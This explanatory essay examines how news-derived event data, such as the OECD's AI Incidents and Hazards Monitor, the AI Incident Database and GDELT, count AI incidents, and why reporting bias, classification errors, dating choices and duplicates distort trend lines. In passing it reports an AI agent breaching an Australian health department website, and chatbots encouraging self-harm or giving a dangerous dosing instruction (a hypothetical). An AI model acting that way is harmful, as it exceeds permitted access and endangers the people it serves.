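# What News-Derived Event Data Can and Cannot Measure About AI Development

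## How news reports become AI trend lines

News-derived event data are records of single events (who did what, where and when) that people or software extract from news reports. Scholars of war and protest have used such records for decades. More recently, several organizations have begun keeping them for artificial intelligence (AI) and publishing the results as trackers, which are series or scores that they update by scanning the news or the web. The usual unit is the AI incident, an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm. Monthly incident totals are plotted as a line, which people then read as a trend in AI.

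The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs one of the largest trackers, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). When it launched AIM in 2023, the OECD announced that AI incidents were increasing rapidly worldwide. In its *AI Incidents* overview, it calls the increase exponential but acknowledges that press and academic reports probably cover only a small subset of incidents. Growth in that subset is evidence of growth in all incidents only if the subset's share of the total stays the same from year to year. To judge whether it does, readers need to know how an article becomes a data point on the trend line.

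### What AIM sets out to record

AIM follows definitions that an OECD expert group published in May 2024, after more than 18 months of deliberation according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of one of four kinds:

- injury or damage to people's health
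- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to any of these.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) counts hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm, as well as incidents. Five of its eight entries dated 5 December 2026 were hazards. They included a speech on catastrophic AI risk by the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, an investor's warning about human extinction, and a cryptocurrency exchange's new security fund. More speeches about AI can therefore raise AIM's monthly total even if nobody is harmed. Other bodies define incidents differently, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus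 definition as of July 2025.

### One case on its way through AIM

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain's chatbot in Porto tells a customer on Monday to double her dose of a blood thinner, and she spends two nights in hospital. A local paper prints the story on Tuesday, and two national outlets pick it up on Wednesday.

AIM gets its news from Event Registry, a monitoring platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. Event Registry's software groups articles about the same happening into one "event", as with the three Porto articles, and tags that event with concepts. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, AIM has since November 2024 retrieved only events with AI-related tags, such as machine learning, generative AI, self-driving car or facial recognition. If the reporters had written about the pharmacy's "automated help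 line" and nothing else in the text had triggered an AI tag, AIM would have missed the case without anyone at the OECD knowing.

If an event has the right tag, its summary goes to a small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which discards events that seem unrelated to incidents and hazards. A larger model, GPT-4o, then classifies the remaining events as incidents, hazards or unrelated. Next, the same two models classify each article from its own text. The event takes the most common label among its articles, and if no article qualifies, the event is removed.

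This vote can turn an incident into a hazard in the record. Suppose the local paper described the patient, while both national outlets used her case to open features on what medical chatbots might do one day. Two articles are classified as hazards and one as an incident, so AIM files the event as a hazard, even though the woman went to hospital. The OECD illustrates its rule with this same two-to-one split. On a chart with separate lines for incidents and hazards, the journalists' choice of angle has moved the event from one line to the other.

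Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in fields such as harm type, severity, affected groups and country. It uses the top three articles, each from a different outlet, ordered according to the outlet's ranking in its own country. The model does this once, when the event enters AIM, and the OECD describes no routine for revising the record if, for example, a patient dies ten days later.

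The software also checks whether AIM already holds the event. It converts the new summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then finds the ten existing summaries whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the new one, a measure based on the angle between them. Then o3-mini judges whether the new event belongs with any of the ten. If not, the software creates a new record.

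This process runs daily on events that are one to four days old, which gives outlets time to cover a story. Articles published within that window are added to the event, but the OECD warns that later ones are likely to enter as separate events. If the Porto customer sues three weeks later and the wire agencies report it, AIM may well gain a second record of the same overdose.

The OECD gives two figures for how many incidents and hazards its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) detects each day. One is around 10, drawn from about 1,000 AI events, and the other is an average of 30. Growth in the running total is closer to the higher figure. AIM held about 14,652 incidents and hazards on 2 May 2026, and the OECD's lists held 18,935 on 10 November and 19,660 on 5 December. The total therefore grew by about 22 a day between May and November and 29 a day over the last 25 days. The OECD is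 reprocessing older entries, which may also have changed the totals, so neither rate measures daily intake exactly, but "around 10" looks out of date.

### The same case in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database (AIID), which the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, depends on stories that anyone may submit, and it asks for doubtful cases as well. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets the rules that editors follow. A news article or court filing is a "report", which counts as evidence. An "incident ID" is the editors' own short account of the event, and it can have any number of reports.

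Before opening a new ID, an editor searches for an existing one and asks five things:

- Is there a specific event?
- Can one identify an AI system?
- Would the harm probably have happened in much the same way without it?
- Was there harm, or a near miss that only some outside factor stopped?
- Does at least one source support the essentials?

Under these rules, the Porto overdose gets one ID, dated to the Monday. Its title probably includes "reportedly", since the AIID records allegations without determining whether they are true. The lawsuit goes under the same ID as another report. The intelligence chief's speech gets no ID because the guide excludes forecasts and speculative scenarios.

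Human editing cannot resolve every ambiguous case. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, a review of more than 750 of the database's incidents, found that some kinds of events are structurally ambiguous and concluded that some uncertainty is unavoidable. Editing is also slow, and its results depend on where the editors look. Between February and April 2026 the database added 109 incident IDs, a little over one a day. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that many concerned earlier years because he had been running concentrated searches in Balkan and other Southeastern European news and fact-checking services. Nine of the 22 records in the largest category, scams with synthetic media, came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, including a Croatian case from 2023. A chart of the IDs by date of entry would show a wave of Balkan deepfake fraud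 in spring 2026, largely because of where one editor had searched.

At the end of April the AIID's numbering had reached 1470, when AIM held about ten times as many records.

### What a count consists of

Both trackers, and any other that works from reports, obey the same arithmetic:

records = events × reporting probability × records per reported event + false positives

The reporting probability is the chance that an event of a given kind appears in the sources a tracker reads. The number of records per reported event rises above one when the data contain duplicates (extra records of the same event) and falls below one when a tracker combines several events into one record. A false positive is a record of an event that did not happen or does not fit the definition. In May 2026, for example, AIM labeled the early detection of wildfires by AI cameras in Arizona and Colorado an "AI incident",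 explaining that the cameras had directly prevented harm.

Now invent two years in which the world stays the same. In each year 100 events happen. In year one the press reports 20% of them and the tracker makes 1.5 records of each reported event, which gives 30 records. In year two AI has become a bigger story, so the press reports 40%, and more outlets over more days produce 3 records of each. That gives 120. The count has quadrupled, and nothing about AI has changed. Some variations on year two:

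| Change from year one | Records, year one | Records, year two | Growth in records | Growth in events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and duplication both double | 100 × 0.20 × 1.5 = 30 | 100 × 0.40 × 3 = 120 | 4 times | none |
| Events rise by half, nothing else moves | 30 | 150 × 0.20 × 1.5 = 45 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Events double, reporting halves | 30 | 200 × 0.10 × 1.5 = 30 | none | 2 times |
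| Events rise by half, with 20 false positives every year | 30 + 20 = 50 | 45 + 20 = 65 | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |

The row in which only events change shows how a poor count can still give a good trend. The tracker misses four events in five, but it gets the growth exactly right because the 0.20 and the 1.5 are the same in both years and cancel when one year's count is divided by the other's. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) relies on this property to compare two periods, provided the measurement protocol stays fixed. If the bias changes between years, that change multiplies the measured growth, and an analyst cannot tell from the records alone whether the extra factor came from press coverage or from the events themselves.

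Even constant false positives distort a trend because they add to the count rather than multiply it, as the last row of the table shows. They matter more for AIM because few of the events it filters are real cases. Suppose 30 of 1,000 daily AI events qualify. If the models misclassify 1% of the other 970 as qualifying, they add about 10 false records to the 30. A model update that halved this error rate would immediately cut the daily count by about an eighth.

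The number of reported events can rise even when the total number of events and the reporting rate for each type stay the same. Suppose the press reports 10% of minor events and 80% of severe ones every year. Out of 100 events, it would report 17 if 10 were severe and 24 if 20 were severe. That 41% increase reflects a more severe mix of events, and an analyst would be wrong to read it as growth in the number of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues note that news-based databases favor acute, dramatic events over chronic and diffuse ones, so a change in the mix of harms could affect their counts in a similar way.

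The "events" term is also hard to interpret, because one record may stand for one injury or for thousands. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found two matching records for 2024, each of a single suicide. For 2025 they found 12, which their software estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Nearly all of those conversations came from two composite stories, one of which reported OpenAI's own estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. They also split events into exposure (the amount of use in which an event could occur) and the rate of harm per unit of use. A tracker can therefore correctly show a rise in events even though each use of AI has become safer, if use has grown enough.

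### Validity and reliability

Validity is whether a measure captures the thing its makers say it measures. Reliability is whether repeating the measurement gives the same result. Researchers often express reliability as Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two coders agree with how often they would agree by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two coders who agree on 90% of items, where luck alone would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.8.

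In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested both reliability and validity. They pooled incidents from three public repositories, AIM, the AIID and AIAAIC, and matched them to the risk warnings that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Two language models coded the same incidents separately, with a kappa of 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk but only 0.66 to 0.84 on which organization had deployed the system. To check validity, the team had two models read the warnings. In 89 of 94 sampled cases, the warning that shared an incident's risk type described the harm that had occurred. Kappa measures only agreement between coders, so it can be high even when the news articles are wrong.

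Whether a count is valid depends on the claim it is used to support. The invented rise from 30 to 120 measures coverage well but is useless for measuring harm. The OECD seems to have recognized this. Between May and November 2026, AIM's subtitle changed from "Automated monitor of incidents and hazards from public sources" to "Automated media discourse monitor of AI incidents and hazards". AIM's count has kept rising, but its share of all AI news events has held steady, according to *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a presentation by AIM's developers.

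Allmendinger and colleagues screened AIM for cases of real harm, merged duplicates and removed overlaps with the other two databases. They kept 6,129 incidents as of September 2026, though the raw list had already passed 14,652 in May. Part of the gap comes from hazards, which AIM includes on purpose.

### Which date goes on the axis

The date of an event and the date of a report about it can be far apart. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department website. An OECD entry on the breach is dated 10 November, when news outlets reported that the prime minister had announced an AI regulator in response. A reader of the monthly series would mistake the breach for a November incident.

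The AIID's editors prefer the date of the harmful event, then the date harm first occurred in a longer episode, then the date of the earliest identifiable event in a series. If none of these is available, they use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, the first public report or, as a last resort, the source's publication. Allmendinger and colleagues found a start date for only 4,276 of their 9,001 incidents. Where they had both dates, the database's date was later than the start of the harm by a median of 117 days, and by at least 485 days in a quarter of cases.

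A trend line based on report dates lags behind events and jumps when a court ruling or a minister's speech prompts new reports. One based on event dates always dips at the recent end, because reports of the latest events have yet to arrive, and the dip disappears over the following year or two. Allmendinger and colleagues date incidents to 1 January when only the year is known, which they note inflates every first-quarter count.

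The choice of date can also change a finding. Switching all incidents to the later, database date moved 106 cases into the group in which the company had warned of the risk beforehand, even though those companies had filed their warnings after the harm began.

### AIM's break in November 2024

A series break is a point where a change in method or sources makes earlier values not comparable with later ones. AIM has a large one at November 2024. Until then, according to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, a classifier took single sentences from English-language articles, picked out pairs of named things (such as Tesla and Autopilot) and estimated the probability that the sentence described an AI incident involving the two. In tests, 89% of the sentences it flagged were correct (its precision), and it flagged 90% of the sentences that did describe an incident (its recall). For the type of harm,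 both figures were 57%.

Under the OECD's earlier definition, an incident included any unexpected event in which an AI system deviated from expected performance in a way that might compromise safety, fairness or trust, and a simple statistical credit score counted as AI. The OECD changed the definition, the classifier and the unit of text in the same month. Charts of harm types that span the change are especially unreliable, because about four in ten of the older labels were wrong.

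The OECD is now re-annotating the older entries with the new method, which should help. It describes this as reprocessing incidents and hazards it had already collected. If it does nothing more, the work can remove old mistakes but cannot restore events the old classifier missed. If a past year had 100 true incidents, the old classifier, at the rates measured in testing, would have caught 90 and added about 11 false ones. Re-annotation would remove the 11 and leave the 90. If the new models then caught 97 out of 100 the next year, the repaired series would show 8% growth even though the number of incidents had not changed. The real shortfall in the early years may be much larger, because the old system took in English articles, while recent entries cover many events in Korea, Vietnam and Taiwan. Until the work is complete, the count for a past year can also differ from one download to the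 next.

Smaller breaks in the data come with less notice. The second version of the AIID's guide, from October 2026, allows a campaign and one of its events to have separate IDs. It also adds vocabulary for AI agents, which will make agent incidents easier to find after that date. AIM appears to have changed again too. The OECD's method description lists three classes, which are incident, hazard and unrelated. In November 2026 the explanations that accompany AIM's entries began to include a further class, "Beneficial Use", among the options. That class is absent from the entries of early May, when AIM recorded the wildfire cameras as an incident. If the OECD added the class in between, events like that one are no longer counted as incidents, and the series has another break, which the method description does not date.

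## Audits of the records: does the data say what the article said?

If a language model records a story about a planned lawsuit as an injury, the mistake isn't visible in the trend line. To find it, someone has to compare the record with the article. Few people have done this for AI trackers, but political scientists have done it for years with records of wars and protests. Their results give a rough idea of how many errors to expect and which ones matter.

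Four datasets account for most of that work. GDELT (the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone) is by far the largest. Its software collects news from around the world every 15 minutes, and it added about 63 million event records a year between 2015 and 2024. ICEWS (the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System) began at DARPA, the US military's research agency, to help American policy analysts predict foreign crises. Both projects use software for coding, which means turning text into structured records. The programs break a sentence into subject, verb and object, then look up the action in CAMEO, a codebook that defines categories of conflict and cooperation and gives rules for applying them. If the US secretary of state complains about Russian support for Syria, the record reads "US government, disapprove, Russian government".

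People code the other two datasets. At ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data), about 200 researchers who know the regions they cover and the local languages record political violence and unrest every week, and reviewers check the records in three rounds, according to *LEMONADE* (2025), a paper about a dataset built from ACLED's records. Researchers at the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden record only events in which an organized group used armed force and killed at least one person.

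### Following GDELT's links

The best-known audit, published in *Science* by Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016), used the web addresses that GDELT gives for most of its records. They collected all 431,549 protest records up to 2 July 2014, of which 344,481 had a valid link, and extracted the text behind each link. Filtering by keyword and date and removing duplicates left 113,932 events that looked very likely to be protests happening at the time. A machine-learning model classified only 49.5% of these as actual protests, which roughly matched the result for 1,000 records that people had coded. Overall, 21% of the valid links led to a true protest.

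Singer's university news report on the study, in *Study*, said that 21% of GDELT's reported events referred to real protests. This is slightly too harsh because it counts duplicate records as failures along with errors. If four newspapers covered one real march and GDELT made four records, the filtering would leave one. The team also appears to have counted web addresses rather than records, since half of 113,932 is about 16% of the linked records and one article can produce several. A better estimate of how often a distinct, plausible-looking record describes a protest is 49.5%, which is still low.

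Much of the error came from misread words. GDELT's software matched patterns against a dictionary, so a candidate "protesting" a rival's comments could be recorded as a street protest. *Measurement of event data from text* (2025) gives a similar example of a prime minister who "attacked" an opponent in a debate, which a program may record as physical conflict. Coding one sentence at a time also removes the context that tells a reader an event happened years ago.

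ICEWS did better. About 80% of its keyword-filtered protest records passed the same kind of test, though it also contained duplicates. Predictive Heuristics' *GDELT and ICEWS, a short comparison* gives an earlier figure of about 75% accuracy, as judged by trained human coders. That figure came from researchers who had worked on ICEWS, and *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014), by participants in the same project, acknowledged that all evaluations of ICEWS coding up to then had been internal. The two figures are close, but the 80% covers only protest records that had already passed a filter.

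Wang and colleagues also tested reliability by checking whether different datasets recorded the same protests. They compared GDELT and ICEWS with SPEED, a University of Illinois database in which human analysts code events with the help of software. A match required only that both datasets had a protest on the same day. SPEED matched GDELT 17.2% of the time and ICEWS 10.3% of the time. Across Latin America, the average correlation between the GDELT and ICEWS event series was 0.317, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together.

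Coding errors cannot fully explain those low numbers, because the projects drew on different newspapers. A protest that appeared in only one project's sources counts as a disagreement even if both projects coded their articles correctly. Agreement improved when the team used weekly or monthly totals, and during large surges such as the Venezuelan protests of early 2014. An AI tracker with poor individual records might therefore still show a very large jump in the right month, but its small month-to-month changes would be much less reliable.

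### Why one audit finds 55% and another 95%

Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Research on the Development and Application of the GDELT Event Database*, randomly sampled 1,200 GDELT records from 2021, all with working links. Three researchers checked 400 records each, finding the relevant sentences in the article and judging whether the record had the right participants and type of event. They counted incomplete entries as correct, but these key fields were still only about 55% accurate, with little difference between English and other languages.

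Students at Columbia University's journalism school reviewed 100 random GDELT events from Syria and got what looks like a much better result. The first actor was right in 94.7% of cases, the second in 80.0%, and the event code in 77.6%. The first actor's location was right in 84.2% of cases and the second's in 72.6%. The GDELT Project's *Columbia Journalism School Studies Media Coverage of Syrian Conflict Using GDELT* presents these figures as evidence of high accuracy.

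These are scores for single fields, and most uses of event data need several fields to be right at once. If errors in different fields are independent, the chance that a whole record is right is the product of the field scores:

| What a user wants to know | Fields that must be right | Share of records right |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of event it was | event code | 78% |
| Who did what to whom | event code, both actors | 0.776 × 0.947 × 0.800 = 59% |
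| Who did what to whom, and where | event code, both actors, both locations | 0.588 × 0.842 × 0.726 = 36% |

The middle row is close to Hong and colleagues' 55%, so the two audits nearly agree if Hong and colleagues marked a record wrong when any of the three fields was wrong. That row assumes that errors in the three fields are independent, but a garbled article probably causes errors in several fields at once, which leaves more of the other records free of errors. Without the assumption, the Syrian scores are consistent with between 52% and 78% of records having all three fields right.

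The audits also covered different material. In coverage of the Syrian war, the same few actors recur and "attack" usually means a literal attack. A worldwide sample includes sport, crime and business, where the same verbs mean other things. As far as the published designs show, neither audit had two people judge the same record. With 1,200 records, the sampling error on the 55% is less than three points either way, but stricter judges could change the figure by much more.

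As with reporting rates, low accuracy need not distort a trend, but a change in accuracy will. Suppose a tracker publishes 1,000 records in each of two years, and better software raises the share that is correct from 55% to 75%. The published count stays flat, but the number of correct records rises from 550 to 750, or 36%. Detecting this requires a separate audit of each year's records, with the same instructions and ideally the same judges.

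### How often people agree with each other

All these audits treat a human reading as the truth. People reading the same article disagree more than one might expect, and the usual measure of it is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose Ana and Ben read the same news reports. Ana records 10 events, Ben records 8, and 4 events are on both lists. If Ana's list is treated as the truth, Ben's precision is 4/8 and his recall is 4/10, so F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.9, or 0.44. If Ben's list is treated as the truth, precision and recall swap and F1 stays the same, which makes it a convenient measure of agreement between two people when neither is the authority. F1 ignores the sentences in which neither of them recorded an event. Counting those would make the agreement look much higher, since most sentences in a newspaper contain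 no event.

Ana and Ben do about as well as professional coders. *Constructing an Annotated Corpus for Protest Event Mining* (Makarov, Lorenzini and Kriesi, 2016) cites an evaluation in which two human coders reached an F1 of 45% on 1,000 news reports, using only CAMEO's top-level categories. Makarov and colleagues tried to do better with a smaller codebook, 30 short news agency reports and doctoral students in political science as coders. Their coders reached 58.2% for the combination of event type, place and date. Once two coders had agreed on those, they matched on the protesters' identity 78.1% of the time and on crowd size 93.2% of the time. So most of the disagreement was over whether there was an event to record and what kind it was.

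This is why the 75% for ICEWS does not mean that software codes events more accurately than people. The coders there seem to have judged records that the software had already made, and it is easier to accept a reasonable record than to produce the same one independently. ACLED's own quality check has a similar design. *LEMONADE* reports that ACLED's reviewers compared 1,265 random events with the codebook and found 5 wrong event types, 32 missing participants, 12 wrong locations and 30 other problems. Even if every problem was in a different event, only about 6% of the events had one. But the reviewers belonged to the organization and had its finished records in front of them, so this figure is little evidence of what a second team would have written from scratch, and it does not measure how many events ACLED missed.

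Schrodt and Yonamine, who favor automated coding, call human coding "anything but flawless". *Challenges and Applications of Automated Extraction of Socio-political Events from Text* (Hürriyetoğlu, Tanev and colleagues, 2022) summarizes a keynote in which Scott Althaus and J. Craig Jenkins argued that researchers tend to accept the human "gold standard" without testing it, and should validate human coders as well as software. Their framework lists 19 types of error that can affect event data.

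### Language models as coders

AIM's language models are much less likely than a dictionary-based coder to confuse a debate with a battle, but they may still fail to follow the codebook. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) describes tests for this.

Their codebook was PLOVER, a newer relative of CAMEO. Under its rules, if an Algerian activist announces a hunger strike against the security forces, the code is "threaten". If he carries it out, the code is "protest". If he ends it after negotiations, the code is "yield", which counts as cooperation. This makes coding hard, because all three sentences contain the words "hunger strike" and a coder who chooses codes by topic will get two of them wrong.

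He and colleagues gave four open models 1,033 texts with the two parties already marked and asked them to assign each one to one of 15 categories. They scored the answers by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, which counts rare categories as much as common ones. Given only the category names, the models averaged 0.457. Short definitions raised this to 0.574, and examples plus rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.633. Sorting events into only conflict or cooperation was easier, with a score of 0.893 even without definitions. On the 15 categories, an older dictionary-based program scored 0.463, and a specialized system with a hand-built decision tree scored 0.824.

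Then they reversed the order of the codebook entries and changed nothing else. On a subset of 312 texts, 21.2% of the answers changed, but accuracy only moved from 0.619 to 0.625 because the models gained about as many correct answers as they lost. A project that checked only overall accuracy after editing its prompt would miss that about one record in five had changed category.

In another test, the team shuffled the names among the definitions, so that the definition of a protest, for instance, carried the name "mobilize". Scores fell to 0.081 with the fullest codebook. The models may have relied on the familiar meanings of the names and ignored the definitions, but the prompts also still contained some of the original names, which may have lowered the scores. He and colleagues say the test cannot separate the two explanations.

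The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. The models that AIM uses are more capable, and the best models of late 2026 are far more so, so both would probably score higher. The OECD could still easily check whether the order of the list affects AIM's labels. It could run one week of articles through its classifier twice, with the classes in a different order the second time, and publish how many labels changed. This would be worth doing whenever the list changes, as AIM's seems to have done with "Beneficial Use".

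There is one small audit of this kind on AI incidents. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) had several language models decide whether each incident was a case of people relying too much on AI. One of its authors, who did not know the models' votes, then labeled 100 incidents by hand. The models and the human agreed on 78, for a kappa of 0.53. Each side labeled 37 incidents as overreliance, and the reported precision and recall of 0.703 imply that 26 of these were the same ones. So the total was exactly right and three in ten of its members were wrong. Somebody counting overreliance cases would have been well served in this sample, and somebody studying what the cases had in common would not. The paper itself considers the labels good enough to describe trends, but wants more validation before anyone tests for a significant change at a particular moment.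 (It also describes the sample as half positive by the models' vote, which does not fit the 37.)

### Error or definition

Two datasets can disagree about a country even when both record their source articles correctly. Öberg (2025) argues this at length in *Measurement Sophistry*, against Clionadh Raleigh, Roudabeh Kishi and Andrew Linke, who compared four conflict datasets in 2023 and judged the other three inferior to ACLED. Neither side is neutral, since Raleigh created ACLED and Öberg directs UCDP.

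Raleigh and her coauthors took all four datasets to be measuring political violence broadly, and concluded that UCDP's strict rules exclude much of it. Öberg replies that UCDP never set out to measure anything that broad. It covers fighting that involves a state, fighting between organized non-state groups, and one-sided killing of civilians, and it includes a conflict only if it causes at least 25 deaths in a calendar year. He says a dataset that mixes in other kinds of violence gives researchers a worse measure of civil war. He is right about this, because a dataset's validity depends on what it is used for.

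ACLED and UCDP differ on the Philippines because ACLED's definition includes events without deaths and UCDP's does not. But the claim that UCDP had no record of the Pokot militias in Kenya was false, according to Öberg. He lists nine conflicts in UCDP's data between Pokot and other groups from 1997 to 2020, with more than twice as many deaths as ACLED records.

Raleigh and her coauthors reported that ACLED recorded 6,739 civilian deaths in Mexico in 2021 and UCDP only 28. The UCDP figure covered only its one-sided category. Across all its categories, UCDP recorded almost 19,000 deaths in Mexico that year. It identified 110 of the dead as civilians and 262 as gang members, and left the rest as "unknown" because the sources rarely specify which a victim was. ACLED's total was about 8,320, which Öberg calculates from the published percentage. So UCDP recorded more than twice as many deaths but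 far fewer civilian deaths, and much of the difference in civilian deaths comes from how each project handles articles that don't specify who the victim was. AI reports often lack similar details, such as whether a fraudster really used an AI voice or the victim only thought so. The rule for coding such cases can change a count a great deal, and comparing the records with the articles won't show that the rule is wrong.

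The two sides also disagree about whether definitions should change. Raleigh and her coauthors think that violence takes new forms and that fixed definitions miss them. Öberg answers that nobody can measure a trend if the definition keeps changing. He has the stronger case for trend lines, but the objection has some force for AI, where a definition frozen in 2020 would have barely covered autonomous agents. A tracker can address this by counting events under both the old and new definitions for a year or two, so that readers can see how large a jump the change produced.

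### Harm to workers in two AI databases

Different definitions explain part of the tenfold gap between AIM and the AIID. Excluding hazards, Mengesha and colleagues count 9,218 incidents in AIM and 1,460 in the AIID, a ratio of about six to one. This ratio is still rough because the AIID accepts near misses, some of which AIM would classify as hazards.

Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, looked for harm to workers in both AIM and the AIID. On 1 August 2024 he downloaded every US incident since January 2023 for which AIM listed workers among the affected groups. There were 600, based on 6,744 news reports. The AIID had no such field, so he searched the reports behind all 721 of its incidents for seven terms, including "hiring", "firing" and "worker death". The search found about 126 incidents, and he kept 57 after reading them.

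| | AIM | AIID |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 600 | 57 |
| Period | January 2023 to August 2024 | the whole database |
| Who decided that workers were affected | the tracker's software | Ledford, after a keyword search |
| Harm that had not yet happened | included (35% of the 600) | excluded |
| Hiring, firing and leadership changes inside AI companies | could be included | excluded |

The gap between 600 and 57 does not show a tenfold error in AIM. Dropping the 35% that AIM marked as future threats leaves 390. AIM also applied "workers" to people who build AI, such as engineers under pressure, whereas Ledford was looking for cases in which AI had already affected people's work. He did not recode the 390, so the number that would meet his criteria is unknown. He also downloaded the data before AIM changed its method in November 2024, so the current models might label the same stories differently.

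The figure of 57 also has problems. All six incidents found by searching for "scheduling" were about labor, but only 11 of the 33 found with "compensation" were, since that word also appears in stories about payments to consumers. Ledford never reviewed incidents whose articles used none of the seven search terms. When only some articles about an incident framed it as a labor story, he had to decide which framing counted. He made those decisions alone, and coders with more practice and a fixed codebook have reached an F1 of only 45%.

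A proper test would take a random sample from each database, have two people apply the same written definition to the underlying articles, and report how often they agreed before reporting how often the databases were right. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) recommends regular audits of this sort to check for misclassification and confirm that recorded incidents meet the criteria. Three of the incidents it cites as examples may not be AI incidents, depending on whose definition is used.

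## Counting one event many times

Even a record that matches its article perfectly should not be counted if the tracker already has a record of the same event. These duplicates distort a trend when they become more common over time.

### Why one event leaves many records

Much of the news repeats other news. Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2019), in *The Production of Information in an Online World*, collected everything that French news media published online in 2013 and traced how each story spread. Only 33% of the content was original, and other outlets reproduced a quarter of the stories in under four minutes. Some outlets share or republish articles routinely. Advance Publications, an American newspaper owner, often syndicates articles among its sites, including cleveland.com and al.com. Portals such as MSN and Yahoo mostly republish other outlets' work. According to Hong and colleagues, MSN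 alone supplies 3.1% of GDELT's records, more than three times Reuters' share.

Rewriting is harder to detect than copying, and software has made it easy. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) classified 8.0% of recent English-language articles, and 31.0% of those in other languages, as wholly or partly AI-generated. An earlier study of 15 million news articles, which *Machines in the Crowd* (2025) summarizes, found that the AI-generated share rose by more than 57% on mainstream sites and by 474% on misinformation sites between ChatGPT's release and mid-2023. Neither study counted how many versions of one story the software produced, so they don't show how many duplicates rewriting causes.

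Follow-up coverage can also cause one event to be counted several times. A death can lead to news stories about a lawsuit, a hearing, a ruling and a settlement, and later to an anniversary piece. Round-up articles mention several old events at once, and a tracker may record the round-up as a new event.

GDELT also makes several records from one article because its software codes individual sentences. *The Drivers of Global News Spreading Patterns* (2023) gives the example of a sentence in which the US criticizes Russia for sending troops to Crimea, where a clash has injured ten civilians. GDELT would turn it into three events. In the lecture *Global Database of Event, Language and Tone*, the computer scientist Deepti Joshi found that 186 GDELT records came from a four-paragraph local story about a university's vaccination rule, while only one came from a long *New York Times* live page.

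*Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) matched 27,441 articles in three languages to 470 disasters and terrorist attacks in 2020, an average of 58 articles per event. Events with higher death tolls and events in wealthier countries received more coverage.

### How much it inflates conflict data

GDELT reported 59,422 protest events in India in 2016, six to seven times as many as ACLED (about 9,600) or ICEWS (about 8,500). Joshi, who wanted to use GDELT to study the causes of unrest, blamed heavy duplication.

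Duplicates explain only part of the gap. Joshi's most aggressive merging rule, applied to Indian protests in 2020, kept 26% of the records. The same rate would leave about 15,700 of the 2016 records, still well above ACLED's total. The rest of the gap presumably comes from false positives, which earlier audits found in large numbers, and from differences in sources and definitions.

Hong and colleagues measured a much lower rate of duplication in GDELT's US records for 48 days in 2021. They counted a record as a duplicate only if it had the same participants, type and place as another record less than 24 hours away. This rule flagged 1,367,141 of 6,640,748 records, or 20.6%. (Their own figures for GDELT's size and the US share imply a sample about a third as large, so the actual sample may include other countries.) Joshi's rules removed between 32% and 79% of US protest records for 2020.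 The two studies covered different years and kinds of event, but the measured rate clearly depends a great deal on how a duplicate is defined.

Duplicates also explain much of the difference between the GDELT and ICEWS trends. According to *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, ICEWS held 18.5 million events for 1991 to 2013. Its monthly totals rose exponentially from 1996, as news moved online, but were fairly constant from 2001 on. GDELT's totals kept growing exponentially with the number of stories. Predictive Heuristics explains that ICEWS was meant to be a chronology of what happened, and GDELT a catalog of what the media reported. If the number of articles about each event quadruples, a perfect chronology stays the same length, but a catalog with one record per article becomes four times as long.

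A flat event count over time does not prove that deduplication worked. The ICEWS researchers judged their correction successful on the assumption that the number of events in the world stays roughly constant over a few years. If events had increased, the same flat count would mean that the correction had removed real growth. AI use is growing too fast to assume a constant number of AI incidents, so a tracker's makers cannot tell from the trend in their counts whether they are merging reports correctly.

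### Four ways to find a duplicate

The Porto case from earlier, in which a pharmacy chatbot told a customer to double her dose, could produce all of these articles:

| Article | What links it to the first report |
|---|---|
| The same news agency text on a portal | exact matching |
| The agency text with a new headline and its last paragraph cut | near-identical text |
| A rewritten version in English | same company, place and date |
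| A report of the customer's lawsuit three weeks later | a judgment that both stories concern one overdose |
| A feature on five chatbot mistakes, including this one | nothing, because it covers five events |

**Exact matching** compares texts or web addresses. It takes little compute, but it misses duplicates that differ by even one character. It can also merge separate events when one article covers several. Joshi found an article in the *Kashmir Times* with 29 GDELT records and 14 event codes. Merging by web address reduced the 29 records to one, which Joshi rejected as invalid. Merging only the records that also shared a date, a location and a broad event type left ten.

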